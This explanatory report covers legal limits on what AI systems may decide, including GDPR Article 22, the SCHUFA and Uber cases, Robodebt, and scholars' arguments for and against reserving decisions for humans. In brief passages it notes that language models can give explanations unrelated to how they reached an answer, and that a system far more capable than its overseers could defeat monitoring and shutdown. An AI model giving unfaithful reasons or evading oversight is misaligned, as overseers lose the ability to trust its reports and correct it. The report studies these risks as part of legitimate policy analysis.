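# Legal limits on what AI systems may decide

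## What does it mean to limit what an AI system may decide?

Public offices, banks, employers and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort applications, score risks, propose decisions and sometimes make them. Lawmakers have set rules on how much weight a system's output may carry. Some rules ban certain uses outright. Others let a system decide as long as a person can intervene, and others reserve particular decisions for a human official. The rules vary between countries and fields, but all of them determine who or what has the power to decide.

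In this report, decision authority is the power to settle a matter so that the outcome takes effect without anyone else's approval. A caseworker who can award a benefit by pressing a key has it, but a trainee whose every award needs a supervisor's signature does not, however good the trainee's judgement. Delegation means giving decision authority to another person or to a system while remaining answerable for its use. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, likewise separates delegation from merely splitting up work, because delegating also assigns responsibility and authority, which brings in accountability for the outcome.

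Statutes let ordinary computer programs make decisions well before current AI. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia has a similar clause, section 6A of its Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which Services Australia lists in its *Social Security Guide*.

### Four roles in one benefit claim

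In 1978 the engineers Sheridan and Verplank published a scale of ten levels for dividing work between humans and computers. Low on the scale, the computer suggests an option. Higher up, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and higher still, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At the top, it acts alone and ignores the human. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces the scale and a later refinement that splits automation into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

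For legal purposes, distinguishing four roles is usually enough. An AI system can supply information, recommend an outcome, decide subject to a human veto, or decide finally. A final decision takes effect without anyone's approval, though the person concerned may still be able to appeal.

Suppose a woman applies for a means-tested housing payment and declares an income of £900 a month. Tax records show £1,150, which is over the limit. The extra £250 is the last wage from a job that has ended, so she qualifies.

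If the system only supplies information, it fetches the tax record and puts it next to her form. The official sees that the two figures differ, rings her, learns about the old job and awards the payment. She could explain the difference to the official before he or she decided, and the official can give reasons for the award.

If the system recommends, the official opens the file and finds a proposed refusal. Little has changed in law, since nothing reaches the claimant until the official signs. But disagreeing with the system takes more work than agreeing, because the official has to make a phone call and write a note to justify it instead of just clicking. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool of this kind that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European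 Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

If the system decides subject to a veto, it schedules the refusal letter for Friday, and the letter goes out unless the official stops it. An official with two hundred letters due on Friday may read only forty of them, and the claimant cannot tell whether hers was one of the forty.

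If the system makes the final decision, it may send the refusal within seconds of the application. The claimant then has to notice the mistake, work out that the program counted a job she no longer has, and ask someone to look again. An official sees her case only if she asks. Otherwise, officials only set the income rule, test the program and answer for its errors. The advantage is speed, since a claimant whose figures agree can get her money the same day. An office can also let the system decide some cases and pass others to an official. The EDPS says an automated welfare system should hand a case to a human when income records conflict with declared income, which is almost exactly what happened here.

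*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while a manager keeps the formal right to sign off. Most of the limits below allocate formal authority, because legislators can specify who must sign off more easily than they can regulate how much attention that person pays. It is a separate question whether rubber-stamping, which means approving an output without real scrutiny, satisfies these limits.

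### The forms a limit can take

A ban on a use means the AI system may not be used for that purpose in any role. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans some forms of social scoring, in which a score for people's behaviour or characteristics leads to detrimental treatment. As the National Law Review points out, the Act's bans apply regardless of safeguards or oversight, so having a person approve the result would not make the practice lawful.

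A reserved decision is one that a rule requires a human to make, whatever an AI system recommends. The system may still help with the case. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), follows such a rule as a matter of policy. When it extended automated sorting to all temporary resident visa applications from abroad, IRCC (2022) stated that only an officer can refuse an application and that the system does not recommend refusals.

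Permission within bounds lets a system decide only within set limits. A benefits office might let a program award heating grants of up to £300, to existing claimants, until the end of March, and only where the office could recover a mistaken payment. That rule sets bounds of amount, subject, duration and reversibility. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control for AI systems, describes further bounds, where authority holds only under a stated condition, such as being in a particular region, or only once several people have jointly authorised it.

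Requiring a human to approve an action does not make the action easier to reverse. A wrongful eviction, for example, is just as hard to undo when an official has signed off on it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats approval and reversibility as independent. The workflow's design determines whether a human must approve an action, while reversibility depends on the action itself and how difficult it is to undo in practice.

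A limit can allow a system to make only favourable decisions, so that a person decides any case that might be refused. Scotland's Winter Heating Payment works this way. According to Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making*, the computer makes the award if the claimant meets the criteria. Otherwise it makes no automatic award, and caseworkers handle manual applications. As early as 1992, the European Commission accepted that a bank could approve loans on an automatic score alone, provided that a low score led to something like a "flesh and blood" study of the case before a final answer.

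The case for this form of limit is that a mistaken yes rarely hurts the person who receives it. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, doubted that this always holds. An automated service may overlook facts that would have earned an applicant a larger loan on better terms, and the applicant may happily accept the smaller one. Likewise, a job offer based only on a personality test may obscure the candidate's fitness for a better post.

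A second weakness is that automated sorting may influence a refusal even when a human formally makes it. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, its system for overseas visitor visas approves the eligibility of routine applications and passes them to an officer, who checks admissibility and makes the final decision. All other applications wait for a fuller human assessment. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study that describes how automated triage shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. If the study is right, a rule against automatic refusals protects applicants less than its wording suggests.

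A right to human review afterwards lets the system make a decision, which the person can then challenge. Norway implemented the European rule on automated decisions in roughly this form, as a right that each person may choose to exercise, while Belgium implemented it as a prohibition. In Norway, an automated decision could therefore stand if the person never objected. On Bygrave's reading, even a successful objection obliged the organisation only to review its criteria critically, and it could then keep them.

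### Authority, capability and transparency

A limit on an AI system's authority withdraws permission to do something the system is still able to do. A limit on its capability makes it unable to do that thing, for instance because its developer withholds a tool. Organisations often limit people's authority in the same way, as when an engineer who is able to restart a plant still needs a manager's approval. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, base ExxonMobil's internal rules for AI on that comparison. They grade each system separately on what it can do and what it may do. A system's capability limits how much permission it can be given, but does not by itself grant any. The permission scale has five levels, from "hands on", where a human calls the system for each task, to "mind off", where humans only set policies. They expect most real applications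 to stay in the lowest three.

Autonomy is a third concept. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they argue that developers can choose it separately from capability. Their example is a program that runs in the background all day without supervision but has access only to a calculator. It has high autonomy but almost no power to decide anything. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, also warns against equating delegated authority with autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes that most evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks. A regulator can use a high score on such a benchmark to judge what a system might be able to do, but not whether it should be allowed to do it.

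Limiting what a system can access can help enforce limits on what it may decide. *Overlaying Governance* notes that controlling which resources a system can reach is easier than policing everything it might do. A benefits office that wants only its staff to issue refusals can write a policy saying so. If it also denies the program write access to the refusals register, the policy no longer depends on the program complying with it.

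A duty of transparency does not by itself limit an AI system's capability or its authority to decide. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates. An employer who does all this may still let the tool reject people. Transparency can support a limit, however, because people can't contest a machine's decision unless they know a machine made it.

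### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

Limits of this kind are older than modern AI. France passed its law on data processing, files and liberties in January 1978 in reaction to government plans to link files through the national identity number, according to a report of the Assemblée nationale. Section 2 barred courts from basing a decision that appraised human conduct, even partly, on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Government bodies and private parties could use such processing for decisions of this sort, but not as the only basis. A housing office, for example, could use a profile alongside other evidence. Section 3 added a right to know and dispute the data and logic used.

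Few countries followed until the EU included a similar rule in its 1995 data protection directive. The Commission had argued for the rule in 1990 on the grounds that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and lose the chance to do so when institutions judge them on their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's result because it looks objective and incontrovertible.

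Article 15 of the directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right applied only if four conditions were met: there was a decision, it had legal or other significant effects on the person, it rested solely on automated processing, and the processing evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It therefore covered a refusal based on an automated analysis of someone's payment history, but not a cash machine's refusal to pay out because the account was empty, since that involved no evaluation of personal aspects.

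The word "solely" caused the most trouble. Read strictly, the article would cover no decisions, because people write every program. Bygrave proposed a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated if no person exercises real influence on its outcome, even when a person formally issues it. The article also had exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised with safeguards. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it had so many conditions and would fail if any one of them was not met, though he thought the principle behind it was worth keeping.

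The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 carried the rule over as Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. France kept its stricter standard for courts. In April 2018 a parliamentary committee adopted Forteza's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018), which restated that standard next to the European wording.

### Systems that act

All these rules are written for systems that produce a score or an answer about somebody, which then leads to some action. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools and taking actions itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an example in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for drinks that staff wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes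 below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked, and ended the month at a loss. A later version did much better at Anthropic, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console.

The sums were trivial, but it is hard to say where a limit like Article 15 would have applied. Claude did not evaluate anyone's character, and it lost the money gradually through many small purchases and pricing decisions, none of which resembled a decision an official would sign. If a human had been required to approve each one, that human would have been running the shop instead of Claude.

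One way to limit what an AI agent may decide is to sort its possible actions in advance. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, do this for a hypothetical agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge. The agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to a patient or change a standing prescription. The same system can therefore have permission to act within bounds on some matters while other decisions are reserved for people. Arora and colleagues base the proposal on worked examples and the advice of two practitioners, and have not yet tested it on agents in use.

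An agent may also delegate part of a task to another agent, which may delegate part of that to a third, perhaps at a different company. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can pass down such a chain when each agent carries out any request that does not trigger a safety filter. Delegation also makes it harder to apply laws that assume duties can be assigned to clearly separate parties, as Gardhouse and colleagues find the EU's AI Act does. A rule like the British one, which makes an officer responsible for the computer's operation, works only if someone can identify which computer made the decision and who was operating it. Limits on agents may therefore have to cover how many times they can pass on their authority, as well as what they may do with it.

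## Why keep some decisions from AI systems at all?

If an AI system would decide faster or more accurately than an official, reserving the decision for the official causes delays or more errors. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defends such limits but accepts that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes. The arguments for limits differ a good deal in strength, and several support measures other than having a human decide every case.

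### Someone has to be accountable

The most common argument is about accountability. Whoever takes away a person's money, home or liberty should be accountable, meaning that others can punish, overrule or dismiss them. An AI system cannot be accountable in this sense, so a human has to make the decision.

Engin and colleagues distinguish accountability from what they call answerability. Engineers can make a system answerable by logging its outputs, inspecting its logic and auditing its performance, but none of this makes a person responsible for its decisions. Their example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to benefit recipients. Officials gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

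Arguably, the accountable person need not be the one who decides. Under the British rule of 1998, an officer is responsible for the benefits computer without looking at each award. Engin and colleagues answer that people who write a system's rules have decided only the cases they foresaw. They conclude that a human must take part in making each decision that involves fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that nobody can specify in advance. They call these decisions the "non-delegable core".

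This argument is persuasive for open-ended decisions and less so for routine ones. Engin and colleagues themselves describe how ministers have long answered to parliament for thousands of decisions they never saw. For routine decisions, a legislature could satisfy the argument by naming a person who is responsible for the system and has the power to stop it. It would not be enough to have designers, buyers, users and overseers who all blame one another. *How Humans Judge Machines* reports experiments with 5,904 people in which delegating work to AI tended to move responsibility up the chain of command. This suggests that the public looks for someone senior to hold responsible, but the person they blame may not have had the power to prevent the harm.

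### Describing and evaluating

In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), the philosopher Scott Robbins bases the limit on what is being decided, and argues that machines should not make evaluations. He says debates about human control ask how people should supervise a machine before asking whether they should delegate the decision to it at all.

Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, uses a camera image to explain the difference between describing and judging. Software that reports a man and a black bag is describing the image. Labelling the man "suspicious" combines a description with a judgement that something is wrong, and labelling him "bad" is a judgement with almost no description. Under Robbins's proposal, the software may report that someone is alone and loitering, but a person decides whether that is suspicious.

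He gives four reasons in the later paper. Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates. Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. They should not be in a position to change our values. Finally, we judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and current AI cannot provide them.

The last reason is weaker now that language models can offer grounds for almost any verdict, although these may differ from what produced it. The point about measurement remains stronger. A police force could test the label "suspicious" against later arrests, but it would then be treating arrests as the measure of suspicion, and a neighbourhood with more patrols will have more arrests.

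The proposal also depends on descriptions being neutral, which they often are not. "Loitering" implies that the person has no good reason to be there. Whoever programs the camera to report "loitering" instead of "waiting" has already done part of the evaluation.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would instead limit AI decisions according to risk. They would let AI decide alone on routine matters such as data entry, require human supervision for content moderation, and confine AI to a supporting role in surgery or weapons. Ranking holiday photographs by beauty is evaluative but harmless, so Robbins's rule would exclude it and theirs would not. This counts against using evaluation as the only criterion, though a decision's being evaluative is still a good reason for caution when the stakes are high.

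### Judgement by another person

Some people object to a machine judging them even when it judges correctly. They think respect for a person requires a decision-maker who can understand that person's reasons and be moved by them, so if a machine cannot do this, humans should make the serious decisions about people. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that such decisions involve special emotional and moral considerations, which arguments for replacing flawed humans with machines often overlook.

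The most thorough critic of this argument is the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argues that "dignity" is too vague to support a right without further theory, and cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions. He also questions the assumption that people feel more respected by a human. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may discuss a person's failings in public, rank that person within minutes and perhaps dislike them. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

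Others defend the right to a human decision as a chance to ask for mercy. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can claim it as a right.

A related complaint is that machines judge people by group statistics instead of treating them as individuals. Huq tests this complaint with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, and it looks blue to a friend who walks past. If the screen was not blue, the owner was unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Only the friend's evidence depended on what the screen showed at that moment.

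Huq accepts that this difference matters when the state assigns blame or wants to deter people, because a penalty that does not depend on what someone did gives them no reason to behave. It matters less for predictions. He adds that a machine can use individual evidence and a human can rely on statistics, so the example supports limits on the evidence more than limits on who may decide.

Huq's reply shows that people may differ about which treatment respects them, but not that the wish for a human judge is mistaken. A right to ask for a human judge therefore fits the dignity argument better than a rule that imposes one on everybody.

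### A legitimate holder of public power

A magistrate may set a defendant's bail, but a passer-by may not, even if the passer-by would choose better terms. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) uses a version of this example to separate who may exercise power from how well they exercise it. If power over others requires authorisation, and accuracy does not confer authorisation, then being more accurate does not by itself give a system the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls the contrary assumption the "expert/boss fallacy" (cited in Rost, 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*).

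*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a system that classifies benefit claims correctly but leaves the people affected no meaningful way to challenge the rule. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns of "governance by no one" where decisions lack reasons, an identifiable author and a way to have them reconsidered. Huq is less troubled by missing reasons, because the US Supreme Court gives none when it declines to hear a case, and a machine's designers have already built their reasons into it.

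A legislature can authorise a machine to decide, as the British and Australian parliaments did. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that insurers, lenders and employers may already hold their powers legitimately. They are concerned about new power, which often goes to a supplier. When courts began using COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for defendants, its maker Northpointe gained influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent can justify such power, because the systems are opaque and people cannot easily avoid them. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation.

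The argument therefore requires a public decision to delegate that also covers the supplier's design choices. It does not require a human to be involved in each case. As Engin and colleagues point out, the authorisation must also come from the right body. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the rules on data protection and medical devices. A system may therefore comply with UK rules while making decisions about patients of a health service accountable to the Scottish Government.

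### Errors that last and errors that repeat

Every decision-maker makes mistakes, and appeals cannot repair all of them. If a wrong decision would do permanent harm, someone must catch it before it takes effect. For example, cancelling a Robodebt debt could not undo the harm some people suffered after receiving a notice. *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* (Sheehy and Ng, 2024) reports that some lost their housing, suffered severe mental illness or killed themselves.

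A wrong decision can do permanent harm in either direction. A defendant wrongly refused bail cannot get back the months spent in jail, and one wrongly granted bail may commit a violent crime. This is a good reason for delay, a second opinion or a higher standard of proof, but it favours a human decision-maker only if the human catches mistakes that the AI system misses. If the human is the worse decision-maker, keeping the decision from the system will cause more permanent harm.

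Engin and colleagues argue that if an office builds its work around one AI system, later governments may be unable to change course, and future citizens will live with an arrangement they had no part in choosing.

Correlated error, in which one system repeats the same mistake across many cases, distinguishes machines from a body of officials. Sheehy and Ng report that flaws in Robodebt's method produced wrong or inflated debts for over 450,000 people. Suppose a million people claim a benefit, and officials wrongly refuse 3% of them, or 30,000, for assorted reasons. A system wrongly refuses only 1%, or 10,000, but all of them have irregular earnings. Someone refused by one official might succeed with another the next year, but the system will refuse the same people every time.

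Engin and colleagues add that such a pattern may be invisible in any single file. Huq sees an advantage in centralisation, because an agency can correct bias in one program more easily than in thousands of officials. Both points are right, but the agency can correct the bias only if someone looks for the pattern and has the power to act on it. Sheehy and Ng note that Robodebt's recipients wrongly assumed that humans had checked the calculations. Correlated error is therefore mainly a reason to monitor whole systems and to avoid having every office rely on the same one.

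### Skills and control

People who stop making a kind of decision may lose the ability to make it. If they need that ability to notice when an AI system goes wrong, handing the decision to the system gradually removes the human check on it. In the extreme case, this becomes loss of control, where humans can no longer direct or stop the system.

The older evidence that automation can erode skills comes from aviation. An essay in The New Atlantis on Nicholas Carr's critique of automation recounts two plane crashes, one of them in February 2009, as examples of what can happen when automation degrades pilots' skills. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* applies the idea to institutions. Officials learn to give reasons and hear objections by practicing both. An office that rarely does either may keep producing safe outputs while losing the habits that kept it accountable.

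Courts could also lose some of their ability to develop the law if software decided cases, because judges develop it partly by deciding unusual ones. *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof 2019) opens with a reported Estonian plan for software to make initial decisions on claims of up to €7,000, with appeal to a human judge. Huq concedes that a machine may refine its own classifications without producing new rules that people can follow, though he thinks other institutions could produce them.

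People often give up skills without harm, and reserving every case for a human is an expensive way to preserve a skill. Pilots can practise in simulators, and officials could decide a random sample of claims without seeing the system's answer. This argument supports keeping enough people in practice to take a function back from an AI system. The number needed depends on how quickly they would have to take over.

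### What administrative law teaches about delegation

A legislature creates an agency because its members lack the expertise to do the work themselves. It must then control specialists whose work it cannot fully follow and whose aims may drift from its own. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law to address the same problem in AI. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, but most of its lessons also apply to a benefits office that delegates decisions to AI.

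Delegation should have a limited purpose. A 1928 Supreme Court decision requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Congress must also be extremely explicit about what it is delegating on questions of major significance. Caputo suggests that some matters, such as critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI, might stay with humans or with AI under close human instruction.

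Procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A court that cannot tell whether a chemical limit is correct can still check that the agency considered the whole record and gave reasons. Those must be its true reasons, not justifications written afterwards. Agencies must also let affected people comment on proposed rules, which brings in knowledge that officials lack.

For a benefits program, this might mean a statute that says what the program may decide, a record of the reasons for each refusal, a tribunal that can examine those reasons, and a consultation before the program starts.

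The comparison with agencies fails on monitoring. Rost observes that delegation to a central bank or regulator works because the legislature can assess its performance and revoke its powers. A system far more capable than its overseers would understand them better than they understood it. People must be able to see what the system is doing to contest a decision, impose a sanction or shut it down, so these safeguards could fail together. Rost is writing about a hypothetical superintelligence, and the objection is weaker for a program that checks housing claims.

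The duty to give true reasons is also hard to apply to AI systems. People in an agency can leak a document, refuse an unlawful order or testify about why they acted. A language model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that research into models' inner workings, and monitoring of the reasoning they write out, could eventually give a better guarantee of true reasons than agencies do. Rost notes that current methods pick out individual features inside a model but do not explain its decisions. Caputo also says that in many areas administrative law does not fit the problems of AI.

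### The case for a well-calibrated machine

Huq examines the kind of right found in Article 22 of the GDPR, which he takes to mean a right to human involvement after a machine has classified someone. He considers whether accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning or wider social effects could justify such a right, and concludes that in general none of them does.

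He points out that machines often make fewer errors than humans at tasks both can do. One study he cites estimated that machine-led release decisions in domestic violence cases could cut repeat offending among those released from 20% to 10%. Humans are also inconsistent. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges in sentencing rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Other studies found that probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate.

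The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official discovered the mistake. Huq answers that a right of review would also attract people whom the system had correctly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, and that reviewers cannot reliably tell them apart from people like Catherine Taylor. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* makes the same point with wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved.

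For example, suppose a system refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Of the 200 who appeal, 30 were wrongly refused and 170 rightly refused. The reviewer corrects 24 of the 30 mistakes but also reverses 34 of the 170 sound refusals. The review raises the number of errors from 50 to 60, made up of 26 wrongful refusals and 34 wrongful awards. With these numbers, review reduces total errors only if the reviewer reverses fewer than about 14% of the 170 sound refusals.

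However, that calculation treats every error as equally bad. If leaving a family homeless is much worse than paying someone who does not qualify, the office may reasonably prefer the 60 errors. Huq is right that undeserved awards have costs, since the money could have gone to someone in need, but accuracy alone cannot determine how to weigh the two kinds of error.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. He leaves what due process, privacy and equality would add to later work. Officials would audit and repair the system as a whole instead of reconsidering individual outcomes. He mentions that community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to abandon a tool for locating defective water pipes, and that the city found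 far fewer of them after returning to human choices.

His evidence on overrides supports this proposal less strongly than it first appears to. It concerns officials who replaced a prediction with their own, whereas Taylor needed someone to notice that the information about her was wrong. A person can be poor at forecasting crime and still recognise a mistaken record. Sheehy and Ng adopt Huq's proposal, with a monitoring body to enforce it. They also add a "Golden Rule" that leaves refusals to a human, as Scotland's heating payment does. Combining the two seems better than using either alone, because audits find patterns and claimants know facts that an auditor does not. The value of the Golden Rule depends partly on how well human reviewers perform, which a later section examines.

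Huq's position is also closer to Robbins's than his paper's title suggests. He says machines are not suited to decisions with ethical or other normative elements, and for that reason he excludes many questions that courts now decide.

### Which arguments weaken as systems improve

Fixed limits can outlast the facts that justified them. Huq wrote in 2020 that machine learning was poor at questions of cause and effect, but that this might change in less than a decade. A statute that had copied his list of what machines do badly would soon have needed amending. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), a commentary on Huq, warns that a right to a human decision could block such beneficial changes.

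As AI systems become more accurate, the argument from irreversible harm weakens because they make fewer permanent mistakes. The argument from correlated error weakens only in part, because the remaining mistakes may still affect the same people. The arguments from accountability and legitimacy hardly change, since even a perfect system cannot bear responsibility or authorise itself. Greater accuracy also does not help someone who wants a person to hear them.

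The argument about skills and control becomes stronger as AI systems improve. Engin and colleagues describe a paradox in which better performance increases the pressure to delegate decisions while making it harder for any human to second-guess the result. If a limit is based on the error rate, legislators can set a review date or a performance standard that would lift it, but a limit based on who may hold power doesn't need a review date.

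### Five tests and three decisions

Five questions follow from these arguments. They apply when a lawful body has authorised the system and a named person is accountable for it.

| Test | Parking fine | Parole decision | Tumour scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversibility:** can anyone undo a mistake? | Yes, with a refund | No, whether the mistake is detention or release | Often not, if the reading misses a tumour |
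| **Contestability:** can the person learn the grounds and challenge them? | Yes, with a photograph of the car | Only with reasons and a hearing | Rarely without a second expert |
| **Value conflict:** does the decision require a choice between values? | Seldom | Yes, between liberty and public safety | Little in the reading, much in the treatment |
| **Scale:** how far does one mistake spread? | To every driver on a street with a misread sign | To similar prisoners across the system | To every hospital with the same software |
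| **Checkability:** can anyone find out later whether it was right? | Yes | Only for prisoners who are released | Usually, through a biopsy or follow-up |

A machine can issue a parking fine on its own. The driver should be able to appeal to a person, who can consider an excuse such as a medical emergency. The council should investigate if fines on one street suddenly rise.

People should make parole decisions. A system may estimate the risk of reoffending, a kind of prediction Huq thinks machines can do well, but the estimate does not show how much risk justifies another year in prison. Refusals are also hard to check, because a prisoner who stays in prison cannot show that release would have been safe.

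The tumour scan is the hardest of the three for defenders of limits. Reading it is largely descriptive, so it passes Robbins's test, and later evidence usually shows whether the reading was correct. If trials show that a system misses fewer tumours than radiologists do, a rule that gives radiologists the final say could lead to more deaths. A hospital could guard against a shared blind spot, and keep its radiologists in practice, by having them read a random sample of scans independently. The decision whether to operate is separate, and it should stay with the patient and a doctor because it depends on how the patient weighs pain and risk against the chance of a longer life.

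## When may a machine alone decide about a person?

General laws on automated decisions use fewer tests than the five above. They depend mainly on how much of the decision the machine made and how seriously the outcome affects someone, so one rule can cover a loan, a job application and a taxi driver's suspension. An automated decision is one made about a person by technical means without meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer understands the output, weighs other information and has the authority to change the outcome. A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, such as a decision about a job, loan, home, benefit or treatment.

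The European Union prohibits automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies. The United Kingdom has allowed most of them since February 2026, as long as the organisation offers certain safeguards. Colorado and California do not prohibit them, but from 1 January 2027 both states will require organisations to tell people about such systems and, in many cases, to let them ask for a human.

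### What Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Although the article calls this a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. The court's reading matches Belgium's version of the 1995 rule rather than Norway's.

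The word "solely" is as important as it was in 1995. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a score without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. This is close to the relative reading that Bygrave proposed for the older directive.

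A decision has legal effects if, for example, it ends a contract or refuses a benefit that the law grants. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Most targeted advertising falls below this threshold. Unlike the directive, Article 22 does not require the machine to have evaluated anyone's personal aspects, so it can cover a speeding fine that software issues on camera evidence alone.

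An organisation may let a machine alone decide about a person only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. According to the guidelines, an organisation cannot rely on the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work just as well, but an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to produce a shortlist. Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because applicants who fear losing the job can hardly refuse.

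An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data such as health, ethnicity or religion are more restricted and require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

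Unless an exception applies, a person has to be involved before the decision takes effect. Under an exception, the machine may decide first, and a person looks at the case on request.

### When a score is already the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a figure for how likely someone is to repay a loan. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld how it weighted the data as a trade secret. It also maintained that its customers made the decisions.

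In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in this case, C-634/21, that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score to the woman under these rules, and the bank could not explain it because it had not calculated it. In the terms used earlier, the bank kept formal authority while SCHUFA had much of the real authority.

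The Court did not say how strong the reliance must be. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below some level clearly draws strongly on the score. If it refuses 60 of them after looking at their income and savings, that is much less certain, and an applicant who sees only her own refusal cannot tell which kind of bank she is dealing with. The ruling matters most for agencies that calculate scores on their own account. When a supplier merely runs hiring software on an employer's instructions, the employer usually remains responsible for the result.

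### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far was for a simpler case, in which the regulator found no human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents from 2018 to 2022.

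The drivers complained to the French regulator, CNIL, through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes two earlier Dutch fines on Uber, one of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and one of €290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU.

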